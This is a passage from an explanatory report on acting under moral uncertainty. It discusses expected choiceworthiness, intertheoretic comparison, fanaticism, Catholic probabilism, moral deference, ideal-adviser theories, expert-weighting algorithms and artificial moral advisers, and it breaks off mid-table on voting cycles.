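Makins distinguishes the *scale problem* from the *reference problem*. Abdullah faces the first, because his theories may agree about what moral value is but do not fix a common unit for it. The second arises when theories have different conceptions of choiceworthiness, so there may be no common quantity to measure. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only cultivating virtue does. Neither theory contains a rate for exchanging happiness against virtue, and averaging their figures would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

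Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* illustrates the difficulty with someone evenly divided between classical utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent. She can kill one innocent person to save several others. If MEC required her to kill when she could save at least seven, what would make seven the right threshold rather than six or twelve?

Philosophers have proposed several ways of fixing the rate. Jacob Ross suggested working backwards from our judgements about what a person in a given state of doubt should do. Tarsney objects that this leaves the rate unexplained even if the judgements are reliable. Andrew Sepielli proposed finding three options whose differences have the same ratio on both theories and treating those differences as equal in size, but he abandoned the idea because different sets of options can yield different rates. MacAskill compares choiceworthiness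 to electric charge. The unit of charge is arbitrary, but the amount of charge an object has is an objective fact, and on his view options likewise have an objective degree of choiceworthiness that different theories describe. Comparisons between theories could then be true or false, though Abdullah would still need a way to discover the rate.

### What the theories share

Tarsney looks for the rate in the content that theories have in common. His example is Clara, who is sure that consequentialism is true and that pleasure is good in itself, but unsure whether beauty is too. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure counts and 1 − p in a theory on which both count. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon. He then defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. The expected value of an option is

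hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

Clara counts pleasure in full because both theories value it, but she discounts beauty by p, the chance that it has no value. If p is 0.6, a garden that yields 5 hedons and 10 aesthetons has an expected value of 9, so it is better than a party that yields 8 hedons.

Two theories can be comparable even if they value different things. Suppose only pleasure matters on one theory and only knowledge matters on another. Clara can compare them if she also has some credence in a third theory on which both matter, because the third theory contains an exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge. But all such linking theories have to agree on the rate. Clara's ability to compare her two main theories could therefore depend on a third that she hardly believes, and she could lose that ability by taking seriously a fourth with a different rate.

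Abdullah's case suits this approach well. Human welfare counts on both his theories, and cash transfers score 10 on both. If 0 stands for making no grant and the transfers affect only people, the two columns share a unit. Eradication's 15 points on all-species utilitarianism are then 9 for its effects on people and 6 for its effects on animals. On this shared scale, MEC favours leafleting.

Lloyd would still object that a person's welfare may be worth more on the humans-only theory. Tarsney allows that two theories can value the same thing to different degrees. Clara might believe that only pleasure matters if there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, and that beauty matters too if morality rests on what we care about. She would then have no obvious reason to think that a hedon is worth the same in both cases. The method works only for someone who is certain how much the shared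 good is worth, and Tarsney stipulates that Clara is.

He is answering those who reject hedging altogether because some pairs of theories seem incomparable. He doesn't claim that every pair is comparable, but he argues that if some are, we shouldn't give up hedging between those just because we can't compare others. That seems right, but it means MEC gives no answer in the case of killing one to save several, where people might most want guidance.

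### Credence in values instead of theories

Jennifer Carr proposed in "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020) that a person should spread their credence over hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option really is. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* defines an option's expected choiceworthiness as the sum of its possible values λ, each multiplied by the person's credence that λ is the option's true choiceworthiness. If Abdullah is 70% sure that leafleting is really worth 20 and 30% sure that it is worth 0, its expected choiceworthiness is 14. Both of his hypotheses are about the same quantity, so he no longer has to compare two theories.

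Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, accepts that the sum makes sense once someone has credences of this kind, but objects that Carr never shows how anyone could justifiably arrive at them. He describes Extani, who doesn't know whether it is permissible to eat fish because he can't decide between the ethics of W. D. Ross and those of Peter Singer. In a variation, Extani isn't thinking about their theories. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising the expected value of one function, and a lost manuscript in which Ross recommends maximising that of another. Extani can now divide his credence between the two functions, but he has no reason to think that they share a unit, which is the same problem he would face in comparing the theories.

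Aboodi thinks Carr's proposal can work for another person, Inti, whose doubts about eating fish come from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems negligible to her compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is prejudiced. If she supposes that the intuition is sound, eating the fish scores 1 and avoiding it scores −1, because she would miss a meal she craves. If she supposes that it is mistaken and keeps the same unit, avoiding the fish still scores −1, since her frustration is just as bad, but eating it scores −6. If she gives the two suppositions equal credence, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should send the fish back.

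Inti can compare the two sets of figures because she constructed both herself in the same unit. Aboodi points out that the comparison would be just as sound if she called her two suppositions theories. On his account, whether the figures can be compared depends on the source of the doubt. Someone who is torn between experts, or unsure because her peers disagree, typically starts with hypotheses that don't refer to a common unit.

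This is awkward for the adviser model, because a judge can compare reports most easily when she wrote them herself. Abdullah is in Inti's position if he worked out both columns of the grant table himself, by asking what follows if animals count and what follows if they don't. If each column came from a different philosopher, he is in Extani's position and can't assume that a ten means the same in both.

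Theories that only rank options raise a further problem, since a judge can't average a ranking with a number. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether such theories deserve any credence. They can rank giving $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation above giving it $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but they can't represent the bombing as far worse than the other two, which seems absurd. The paper suggests that many theories that appear only to rank options really give them imprecise values, which cover a range, much as Chile's latitude runs from 17 to 56 degrees south. This helps with theories that are vague about amounts. But if a theory truly only ranks, the range has no limits, and the decision rules that still apply would rule out little more than Jane's foie gras, an option that is worse on one view and better on none.

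### Giving each theory the same spread

If the theories supply no rate for converting between their scores, the judge can set one by a general method. MacAskill and colleagues favour rescaling the theories so that their scores have equal variance. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its options' scores from their mean. Dividing each score by its theory's standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, makes the variances equal. This is meant to stop a theory from gaining influence just because its scores are written in larger numbers.

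For Abdullah's three proposals, the all-species scores of 20, 15 and 10 have a standard deviation of about 4.08, and the humans-only scores of 0, 9 and 10 have a standard deviation of about 4.50. One humans-only point is therefore worth 4.08/4.50, or about 0.91, all-species points. This is below the threshold of 1.3, so Abdullah should choose leafleting.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's original example includes a fourth application, for migraine research that would inject rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. It scores −50 on all-species utilitarianism and 0 on humans-only utilitarianism. Both other charities that help people beat it on both theories, and leafleting beats it on one and ties on the other, so nobody would consider funding it. But its presence changes the spreads:

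| Applications received | All-species standard deviation | Humans-only standard deviation | Value of one humans-only point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.08 | 4.50 | 0.91 all-species points |
| Four | 28.37 | 4.76 | 5.96 all-species points |

The new rate lies between 1.3 and 11.7, so Abdullah should now fund eradication. The full calculation gives the same result. Each score below is the credence-weighted average of how far an option lies above or below each theory's mean, in standard deviations. For example, with three applications, leafleting lies 5 points above the all-species mean and 6.33 below the humans-only mean, so its score is 0.7 × 5/4.08 − 0.3 × 6.33/4.50, or about 0.43.

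| Proposal | Score with three applications | Score with four applications |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan leafleting | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Disease eradication | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cash transfers | −0.61 | 0.61 |
| Rat experiments | (not submitted) | −1.50 |

The rat experiments score so badly on all-species utilitarianism that they widen the spread of its scores, which makes the gaps between the three serious proposals relatively small. The worse the experiments score, the stronger this effect. If they scored −120 instead of −50, one humans-only point would be worth about 12.3 all-species points, and the money would go to cash transfers. Abdullah would then be choosing the serious proposal that is worst for animals because the rat experiments were among the applications.

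Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose measuring the spread only over the Pareto frontier. This excludes the rat experiments, so the rate returns to 0.91 and leafleting is chosen again. The same restriction keeps hopeless applications from affecting the worst-outcome disagreement point in bargaining, so neither MEC nor bargaining has the advantage here.

This repair works only in some cases. Suppose the rat experiments were likely to yield a migraine cure and scored 11 on humans-only utilitarianism, one point more than cash transfers. They would then be on the frontier, though they would still come last by a long way in the final sums. One humans-only point would be worth about 6.5 all-species points, and Abdullah would again switch from leafleting to eradication because of an application he would never fund.

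One could fix the rate once by measuring the spread over all possible options instead of those on the desk. A new application would then not change the rate. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that the verdict shouldn't depend on whether this larger set contains hopeless options either, and someone would have to decide what belongs in it. Tarsney notes another problem with fixing the rate separately for each choice, as Ted Lockhart's proposal to equalise each theory's range does. Because the rate between the same two theories varies from one choice to the next, a person can make a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory she takes seriously.

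Normalising over the available options also loses much of what made MEC attractive. With only two options, equal variance makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the side with more credence always wins. Someone with 60% credence that meat is fine should therefore eat it after all. In Abdullah's case, leafleting would still beat eradication if leafleting scored −1,000 or anything lower on humans-only utilitarianism, because the scale widens as the score falls.

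The method also fits the adviser model less well than MEC does. A judge who hears one adviser predict a disaster and the other a minor inconvenience has no reason to rescale their reports to have the same spread. Equal spread makes more sense as a way to divide influence fairly among parties, which fits the name MacAskill and colleagues give their method, variance *voting*.

### A tiny credence in enormous stakes

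If the theories are comparable without such an adjustment, MEC faces the problem of fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are still in the left room. The robot's designers have given it 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, under which going left scores −1 and going right −2. They have given it 0.01 credence in a deontological theory under which abandoning the visible person is a grave wrong, so going left scores −10,000 and going right −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right, so MEC sends the robot right because of a theory in which it has only 1% credence.

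Szabo and colleagues define the complaint formally. A group of theories dominates a decision if the final ranking of the options is the one the group would give on its own, and the remaining theories would give a different one. A rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any initial set of theories and options, one can add theories with a combined credence of at most k that dominate the decision. It is *Pascalian*, after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical however small k is.

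They prove that MEC is Pascalian. Under its formula, a theory with 1% credence prevails if the differences between options are more than 99 times as large on that theory as on its rivals, and a theory with one chance in a million needs differences about a million times as large. *Maximin*, which picks the option whose worst score on any theory is highest, is also Pascalian because it ignores credences.

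Two other rules do better. For each option, the *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest scores, up to a share k of the total credence at each end, and adds up the rest. Szabo and colleagues prove that theories with a combined credence of k or less can't take control in this systematic way, though theories with slightly more still can. When k is 0.1, the robot disregards the deontological theory and goes left. The *highest median* picks the option with the best middle score, weighted by credence, and is not fanatical for any k below 0.5.

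Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that if one theory has more than half the credence, the median rule ignores all the others, whatever the stakes. By this rule, Abdullah should fund leafleting even if it scores minus a million on humans-only utilitarianism. The rule also fails in Jane's case, because if she is more than 50% sure that animals don't matter, the foie gras and the risotto have the same median and she may order either. Trimming creates a sharp threshold instead. With k at 0.1, someone can disregard a theory with 9% credence when its scores are extreme, but a theory with 11% can still determine the choice. Szabo and colleagues lean towards moderate trimming and leave the right amount to later work.

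Both rules also require more comparison between theories than MEC does. Adding 100 to every humans-only figure raises all of Abdullah's totals by 30 without changing their order, so MEC needs only a common unit. Trimming and taking medians depend on which theory gives an option the higher score, and that comparison makes sense only if the theories also share a zero point.

Defenders of MEC can reply that doubt about facts leads to the same problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects are not sentient but has read that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. She devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving insect suffering because of the small chance that insects suffer. She need not doubt her moral view that suffering matters whatever the species, so expected utility theory can lead her to this choice without MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt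 also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule that avoids fanaticism is objectionably timid. Such a rule forbids accepting a tiny reduction in the probability of a payoff in return for a larger payoff, however large the increase.

If this is right, MEC could adopt whatever solution proves best for factual gambles, such as an upper limit on value or a risk-averse decision theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines these and other proposals and concludes that the strategy is open to serious doubt. He also argues that statistical normalisation fails as a remedy.

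The reply shows that fanaticism is no reason to treat moral doubt differently from factual doubt, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to act on the advice. The facts put some limit on how many people or insects a choice can affect, whereas nothing limits the value that a conceivable moral theory might attach to a single lie. Fanaticism could therefore arise more often under MEC than under ordinary expected utility theory, even if the principle is the same. Infinite stakes cause a separate problem because, as Makins notes, an option that is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another has no expected choiceworthiness.

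### The person's own preferences

Makins, writing in the journal *Ergo*, traces three of these problems (theories without suitable figures, the lack of a common scale, and fanaticism, which he calls swamping) to a single cause. Decision theory is usually used to work out how people can best achieve what they want, given what they believe. MEC instead takes its values directly from the moral theories and leaves out what the person wants.

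MacAskill and colleagues bridge this gap by considering a morally conscientious agent, who prefers acting rightly to acting wrongly. Makins replies that conscientiousness comes in degrees. People balance morality against their own interests, and they may be criticised for it, but doing so does not mean they are failing to pursue their ends effectively. MEC therefore either demands more than the effective pursuit of one's ends requires or assumes that people care only about morality.

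His remedy is to replace choiceworthiness with desirability. Instead of asking how much value an option has according to a theory, the person asks how much she would want it, all things considered, supposing that the theory were true. She then maximises

ED(A) = p₁ × d(A | T₁) + p₂ × d(A | T₂) + … + pₙ × d(A | Tₙ)

where d(A | Tᵢ) is how much she desires option A on the supposition that theory i is true.

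This approach can include theories that assign no numbers. For example, someone deciding whether to be honest about a friend's terrible singing may have some credence in an absolute commandment against lying. She can imagine that the commandment is binding and consider how much she would then want to tell the truth. The comparison problem changes too, because all the numbers now measure the strength of her desires. She need not care ten thousand times as much about an option just because its stakes are ten thousand times as high on some theory. A theory in which she has tiny credence will determine her choice only if her desires would be extreme supposing it were true, and Makins sees little to object to in that case.

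The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that comparisons across suppositions are confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins answers that we make such comparisons with beliefs all the time. For example, we can sensibly ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. Another objection comes from the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate people. Makins can accept this view if the motivation is only one influence among others. If moral motivation always overrides everything else, a high-stakes theory would dominate as before, but he doubts that anyone who believes it is always overriding should mind.

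The remedy gives Abdullah unobjectionable advice on how to satisfy his preferences, but he wanted to know which grant to make given his doubts about what is right. Suppose that he finds leafleting slightly distasteful and would value it at 18 instead of 20 even if he were certain that animals count. Its expected desirability is then 12.6, less than eradication's 13.2, so under the remedy he should fund eradication, even though he has learned nothing new about the grants or about ethics.

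If that is his only concern, he has to decide how strongly to want leafleting supposing that animals count, compared with how strongly to want cash transfers supposing that they don't. This is the comparison problem again, now about what to care about. If he matches his desires to the stakes on each theory, fanaticism returns too. If he doesn't, he needs a reason for the discount, and Makins deliberately leaves such reasons to morality and broader theories of rationality. Makins's account changes even the verdict on Jane, who can order the foie gras without being irrational if she wouldn't care about the goose even supposing that animals matter.

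## Following outside authorities, experts and ideal observers

MEC takes a person's credences as given, but few people form their moral views alone. Often someone knows only that one respected authority permits an act and another forbids it. Catholic theologians developed detailed rules for this situation. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at the University of Salamanca, wrote that one may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. By about 1600 most Catholic theologians accepted this doctrine, known as *probabilism*.

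An opinion was "probable" if arguments or authorities could win it the assent of many prudent people, even if it was not more likely than not to be true. Two contradictory opinions could therefore both be probable. The theologians called the opinion that a law forbids the act the "safe" one, because nobody sins by obeying a law that turns out not to exist. The opposite opinion, that the act is permitted, favoured liberty.

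The Jesuit Gabriel Vásquez held that an opinion could become probable intrinsically, through the arguments for it, or extrinsically, through the standing of those who held it. On the prevailing view, five or six theologians known for prudence and learning could make an opinion probable by their authority, provided that they had reached it independently rather than by repeating others, that the Church had not ruled against it and that they had not left serious objections unanswered. A single theologian was enough if he was sufficiently eminent.

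Probabilists applied their rule only to whether an act was lawful, not to the validity of a sacrament or the established rights of other people. If someone had certainly owed a debt but wasn't sure she had paid it, she had to pay at least a share in proportion to the doubt. This looks like the split that the ownership model recommends, except that here a real creditor has a claim. Probabilists also didn't allow anyone to use opposite opinions on the same occasion. A priest who was unsure whether Friday had ended could not both eat meat on the grounds that it probably had and put off his Friday prayers on the grounds that it probably hadn't.

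The rival systems differed mainly in how much support the opinion in favour of liberty needed:

| System | When one may follow the opinion in favour of liberty |
|---|---|
| Laxism | When it is even slightly probable |
| Probabilism | When it is solidly probable, even if the safe opinion is more probable |
| Equiprobabilism | When it is about as probable as the safe opinion, and the doubt is whether a law exists at all |
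| Probabiliorism | Only when it is more probable than the safe opinion |
| Tutiorism, or rigorism | Never, in its absolute form |

The Holy See condemned both laxism and absolute tutiorism. Alphonsus Liguori, who had earlier defended probabilism, adopted equiprobabilism in about 1762. Equiprobabilists borrowed a maxim from property law, that when in doubt the possessor has the better claim. If the doubt is whether a law was ever made, liberty is in possession. If a law certainly existed but may have lapsed, the law is in possession and one must go on obeying it. Probabilists replied that liberty is always in possession, since a law can only bind someone who was free before.

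The main argument for probabilism was that a law binds only those to whom the legislator has made it known. If good authorities deny that a law exists, the legislator hasn't made it known well enough. Equiprobabilists answered that he has then only *probably* failed to make it known, which leaves open whether such a law binds. They also argued that people must try to do what is really right, and that nobody does this by following the less probable opinion. Probabilists replied that this argument would lead to rigorism, which requires taking the safe side every time, because that is the only sure way to avoid wrongdoing.

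In his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism as a source of moral laxity. The charge is most damaging to the version that permits an act if a single authority approves of it, however many others disagree, since anyone who wants permission can keep looking until she finds a theologian who grants it. Pope Alexander VII condemned the letters, but probabilism's reputation never fully recovered from them.

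Pascal's objection points to a difference between probabilism, which treats an authority's opinion as permission to act, and the adviser model, in which a judge treats it as evidence. Suppose Jane thinks it more likely than not that animals matter, but knows of several eminent philosophers who deny it. Under probabilism she may order the foie gras, however strong her own opinion is and however serious the possible wrong. Around 1900 a few theologians proposed *compensationism*, which weighs the importance of the law and the usefulness of the act as well as the probabilities. It found little support, but it is the Catholic system closest to MEC.

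### Deferring to someone who knows better

Secular philosophers have mostly asked whether one should take another person's word on a moral question at all. Nearly everyone in the recent literature finds something wrong with doing so, but Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, does not. He first disputes the claim that there are no moral experts because moral truths are equally open to everyone, which he traces to the Protestant Reformation's rejection of human gatekeepers to salvation. He argues that, barring a huge coincidence, moral truths could be equally open to everyone only if morality had been shaped to fit our abilities, which is hard to reconcile with its being objective. He adds that even if everyone had the same ability to learn moral truths, some people would have learned more of them than others. Children rightly defer to their parents on moral matters, and they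 don't catch up with their parents' moral knowledge the day they become adults.

In Sreenivasan's main example, his poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and asks to stay with him. The flat is tiny and there is a baby living in it. Sreenivasan could offer the floor, find a friend with a spare couch or pay for a modest hotel, and he has no idea whether generosity requires the hotel. His friend Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity, tells him that it doesn't and that the spare couch is fine. He believes her because she is reliable, but he doesn't understand why she is right.

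Pessimists about moral deference think that a person who defers loses something important. Alison Hills thinks he loses moral understanding. In her view, a mature person should see for herself why an act is right, and an act done without that understanding lacks moral worth. Sarah McGrath starts from the assumption that moral deference is off-putting and treats this as a puzzle for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. We happily defer to people who know more about other kinds of fact, so realists need to explain why moral facts seem different.

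Sreenivasan agrees that it is better to understand than to defer, but denies that this counts against deferring. Suppose he can't understand why generosity doesn't require the hotel. He can defer, guess or do nothing. None of these will bring him understanding, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to prefer one to another. Now suppose he could work out the answer, and that doing so would be best. If he defers instead, his mistake is giving up on working it out, and he would have made the same mistake by guessing.

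This seems right about a single decision. Hills's worry is more persuasive about habits, since someone who asks Gina every time may never learn to judge for herself. The worry applies less to the adviser model than to outright deference, because the judge keeps her own reasons and adjusts her credences to Gina's opinion only as far as Gina's reliability warrants. She can also ask for Gina's arguments, which are intrinsic support in Vásquez's sense.

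A harder question is how someone who needs moral advice can recognise a good source of it. Sreenivasan wants a test that gives evidence of reliability, that a non-expert can apply and that isn't itself controversial. He thinks such a test exists for individual virtues. Anyone who has the concept of kindness knows that helping an old lady across the street is kind, and so can notice who reliably does such things. It is then reasonable to trust those people about less obvious questions of kindness, which depend on the same considerations. He leaves open whether there is a comparable test for expertise about what is right all things considered, and he expects such experts to be scarce.

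The test works only among people who already agree about the clear cases, so it doesn't help Abdullah, who wants to know whether the welfare of chickens counts. If he picks his advisers by their kindness to people, he has no evidence that they are right about chickens. If he treats kindness to chickens as a clear case, he has already answered his question. Most disputes between whole moral theories raise the same problem, because choosing an expert tends to presuppose that one side is right.

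The difficulty of identifying moral experts limits the adviser model but doesn't defeat it. A judge doesn't need to know who the experts are, because she can also be uncertain about how reliable each adviser is. An adviser's report should leave her credences unchanged if she thinks the adviser is no more likely to be right than a coin flip, and should shift them slightly if she thinks the adviser is slightly more reliable than that. When experts are hard to identify, the model still gives an answer, but that answer depends mostly on what the judge believed before she asked.

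### When the advisers' preferences make the moral facts

Gina, Medina's theologians and Abdullah's philosophers could all be wrong. According to *ideal-adviser theories* of ethics, though, the right group of advisers could not be wrong, because moral facts consist in what those advisers would prefer. On Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer is an otherwise normal person who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. On one of Peter Railton's accounts, an act is wrong if people in general would disapprove of allowing it once they were fully informed and impartial. Michael Smith and Richard Brandt give similar accounts based on what fully rational people would want.

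These theories appeal to philosophers who want moral facts to be ordinary facts about psychology. They also explain how a person can be mistaken about morality and still be moved by it. She may not know what she would want if she were calm and well informed, but believing that such a person would want her to do something tends to motivate her.

In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks what the moral facts would be if the ideal advisers disagreed. Smith thinks they couldn't disagree. He argues that a desire is rational only if it has a justification that other people can also recognise. If two people with the same full information wanted different things, neither could see her own desire as justified to the other, so at least one of the desires would not be rational.

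Adler replies with the example of Sarah, who is impartial and well informed. She prefers much higher income taxes for the sake of equality, even if they substantially reduce total well-being, because equality fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held. Someone with a different upbringing could fully understand this explanation and still prefer lower taxes. Neither is irrational on the view of rationality familiar from Hume and economics, which requires only that a person's preferences fit together. Adler thinks it is reasonable either to believe or to deny that ideal advisers must agree, and he doesn't claim to refute Smith. He works out what follows from the denial.

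For this he adapts the framework of Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining people's complete rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. Adler's conditions are that:

- if every adviser prefers one option to another, it is morally better, and if every adviser ranks it at least as high, it is at least as good;
- every adviser counts equally;
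- which of two options is better depends only on how the advisers rank those two (*Independence*);
- if the advisers rank two sets of options in the same pattern, the moral facts about both sets have the same pattern.

Unlike Arrow, Adler allows two options to be *noncomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He then proves that only one method meets the conditions if there are more than two options and the advisers could rank them in any way. Under this method, the *Unanimity Rule*, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser ranks it at least as high. If any two advisers have opposite preferences between a pair of options, the pair is noncomparable.

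Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If one adviser ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x and a third ranks them z, x, y, then majorities favour x over y, y over z and z over x. Majority voting would work if ideal advisers could disagree only in limited ways, which is plausible for some questions. Adler doubts that any ideal advisers would prefer more torture of babies to less. But the last condition requires the same method for every set of options of the same size. So if the advisers could disagree without limit about even one set of a given size, the Unanimity Rule applies to every set of that size.

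Suppose that some ideal advisers would accept all-species utilitarianism and others would accept humans-only utilitarianism. Suppose also that Abdullah has received all four applications, including the rat experiments. Each of the three serious proposals is morally better than the experiments, because some advisers rank it higher and none rank it lower. But there is no fact about which of the three is best, and there would be none even if 99 in every 100 advisers favoured leafleting over the other two.

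Adler grants that the rule may find too many options noncomparable, and that one could reasonably give up Independence for that reason. The Borda rule would then be available. But Independence has intuitive support. If a government is choosing between a policy that promotes happiness and one that promotes liberty, it would be odd if the better of the two depended on whether a health policy was also under discussion. Abdullah's near-copies show how serious the problem would be. On an ideal-adviser theory that used the Borda rule, two inferior applications for disease eradication would change which grant was *morally better*, not just the advice he received.

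Another solution would be to count how strongly each adviser prefers one option to another. Adler doubts that moral preferences have strengths that can be compared between people. We easily talk about how much a headache cure would improve someone's life, but it would be weird to say that Ron should give to Oxfam instead of Greenpeace because doing so would make a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction".

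These results don't apply to real advisers. Adler gives every ideal adviser equal weight because their preferences create the moral facts. He notes that if the advisers were only evidence of facts independent of them, some might have special expertise and equal weight would be unwarranted.

### Advisers who share a source

A judge who treats opinions as evidence should also ask where they came from. Suppose two philosophers tell Abdullah that only human welfare counts. He thinks each had a 55% chance of reaching the true view, whichever view that is. He starts with credence 0.7 in all-species utilitarianism and 0.3 in humans-only utilitarianism, so the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of the all-species view. A philosopher is 55/45 times as likely to defend humans-only utilitarianism if it is true as if it is false, so each independent report multiplies the odds on all-species utilitarianism by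 45/55.

If both philosophers are repeating one argument from the same book, and neither has tested it, Abdullah has in effect heard one report. The possibilities in between depend on how likely he thinks it is that the second philosopher simply copied the first:

| The second philosopher | Credence in all-species utilitarianism | Choice under MEC, if the theories share a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly copied | 0.656 | Vegan leafleting |
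| Had an even chance of copying | 0.641 | Disease eradication, by a tiny margin |
| Certainly judged independently | 0.610 | Disease eradication |

Leafleting is the better choice only while his credence stays above about 0.643, so he should fund eradication if he thinks the chance of copying is less than about 55%. Some of what he needs to know about the second philosopher is therefore biographical, such as who taught her and what she had read.

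The Catholic rule that repeated opinions add nothing was a good first approximation, but it is too strict, because someone who examines a borrowed argument and could have rejected it provides some evidence by accepting it. The rule can also be too lenient, because people can share a source without copying each other. Five theologians from one seminary may separately reach the same conclusion because their teachers gave them the same premises. In ethics, upbringing and culture are shared sources, and they can make a wide consensus much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

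### Learning whom to trust

If Abdullah could check his advisers' past reports, he wouldn't need to guess how reliable they were. Machine-learning theory has an exact model of learning from such a record. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes a game in which a learner chooses one of K experts to follow in each of T rounds. After each round she sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the expert did, and she suffers the loss of the expert she followed. Her *regret* is her total loss minus that of the single expert who did best over the whole game.

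The *Hedge* algorithm tells her to choose at random, giving expert a this probability in round t:

pₜ(a) = e^(−η × Lₜ₋₁(a)) / [e^(−η × Lₜ₋₁(1)) + … + e^(−η × Lₜ₋₁(K))]

Here Lₜ₋₁(a) is the expert's total loss so far, and η is a learning rate that controls how quickly she reacts. She can reach the same probabilities one round at a time. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the update as

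new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

after which she rescales the weights to add up to 1.

She can start with unequal weights, and *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) includes a version that allows any initial weights. For example, two experts might start at 0.7 and 0.3, with η at 0.5. If the favoured expert has a loss of 1 in the first round and the other has a loss of 0, the favoured expert's weight falls to about 0.59.

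With equal initial weights, the learner's expected regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT/2. The proof follows the sum of the experts' weights before rescaling, which starts at K. In each round the sum shrinks by at least a certain factor, which depends on the learner's expected loss, so large losses for her make the final sum small. But the sum can never be smaller than the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−η × that expert's total loss). Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives the bound. It is lowest when η is √(2 ln K / T), and the expected regret is then at most

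√(2T ln K)

With two experts, this comes to about 12 after 100 rounds and about 118 after 10,000. The regret *per round* therefore falls from 0.12 to 0.012, and the learner does almost as well as if she had known from the start whom to follow. The guarantee holds however good or bad the experts are, even if an opponent fixed all the losses in advance to mislead her. A more careful analysis, with a larger η, halves the bound. When there are many experts and many rounds, no algorithm can guarantee appreciably less, because if every loss is decided by a fair coin toss, no learner can expect to lose less than T/2, while the luckiest of the K experts will have lost less than that.

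Nobody appears to have proposed Hedge as an account of moral uncertainty, so its application to moral theories here is this report's own. Suppose Abdullah makes a grant every year and treats his two theories as the experts. After a year of leafleting he can find out how many people gave up meat and how many fewer animals farmers raised. But he can't find out whether leafleting was a better choice than cash transfers, because that depends on whether animals count, and so in ethics there is no *observed loss*.

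Seldin also covers a harder game in which the learner sees only the loss of the expert she followed. The learner's regret can then be √K times larger, but she still learns. Abdullah sees no losses at all. If he measures each theory's loss by that theory's own standard, both losses are always zero, and the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3.

He could instead use his own considered judgements, counting a loss against a theory whenever its verdict seemed clearly wrong to him. Philosophers do something like this when they test theories against cases. Hedge's guarantee would then apply, but it would mean only that, in the long run, his choices would conflict with his judgements hardly more often than the verdicts of the theory that fits them best. If his judgements about animals are prejudiced, the theory that shares the prejudice will gain weight.

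Shared sources are also more dangerous when there is no loss to measure. In Hedge, a duplicated expert starts with twice the weight it should have, but this does little harm because the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts, and Hedge soon lowers the weight of both copies if they perform badly. Someone judging moral advisers has no such performance record, so if she counts one argument twice, she has to find the duplication herself.

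### An artificial adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu, in *The artificial moral advisor*, propose an AI system modelled on Firth's ideal observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but unlike Firth's observer it would take the user's own principles and values into account instead of applying one absolute standard. They argue that such a system would respect and even enhance people's autonomy. It would help them reach reflective equilibrium, in which their principles and their judgements about cases fit together, and it would guard against biases and prejudices.

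Starting from the user's values partly answers Hills's worry, since the user does not simply accept someone else's verdict. But it also limits what the adviser can contribute. If Abdullah said he was 70% confident that animals count morally, the adviser could show him what follows from that and where it conflicts with his other beliefs. The adviser's agreement would not be independent evidence that 70% was right, because the figure came from him.

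The hope for autonomy also assumes that people will engage with the adviser's reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants received advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some saw an argument for the advice and others saw only the advice, but it influenced the judgements of both groups. This looks more like deference than understanding, and nobody had established that the source was reliable on the question. One experiment on a single well-known dilemma can't show how people treat advice about their own lives. But if many people consult the same system, their opinions will share a source, and a judge who later asks several of them for advice may not be getting independent opinions.

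## Whether the choices stay consistent

Abdullah's grant is a single decision, but people make many. A rule that gives sensible advice about each decision can still lead to a series of choices that makes no sense as a whole.

### Votes that go round in a circle

Newberry and Ord see this as a major theoretical problem for the moral parliament. They imagine a person who divides her credence equally among three theories, which rank three options as follows:

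| Option | Theory 1 (credence 1/3) | Theory 2 (credence 1/3) | Theory 3 (credence 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
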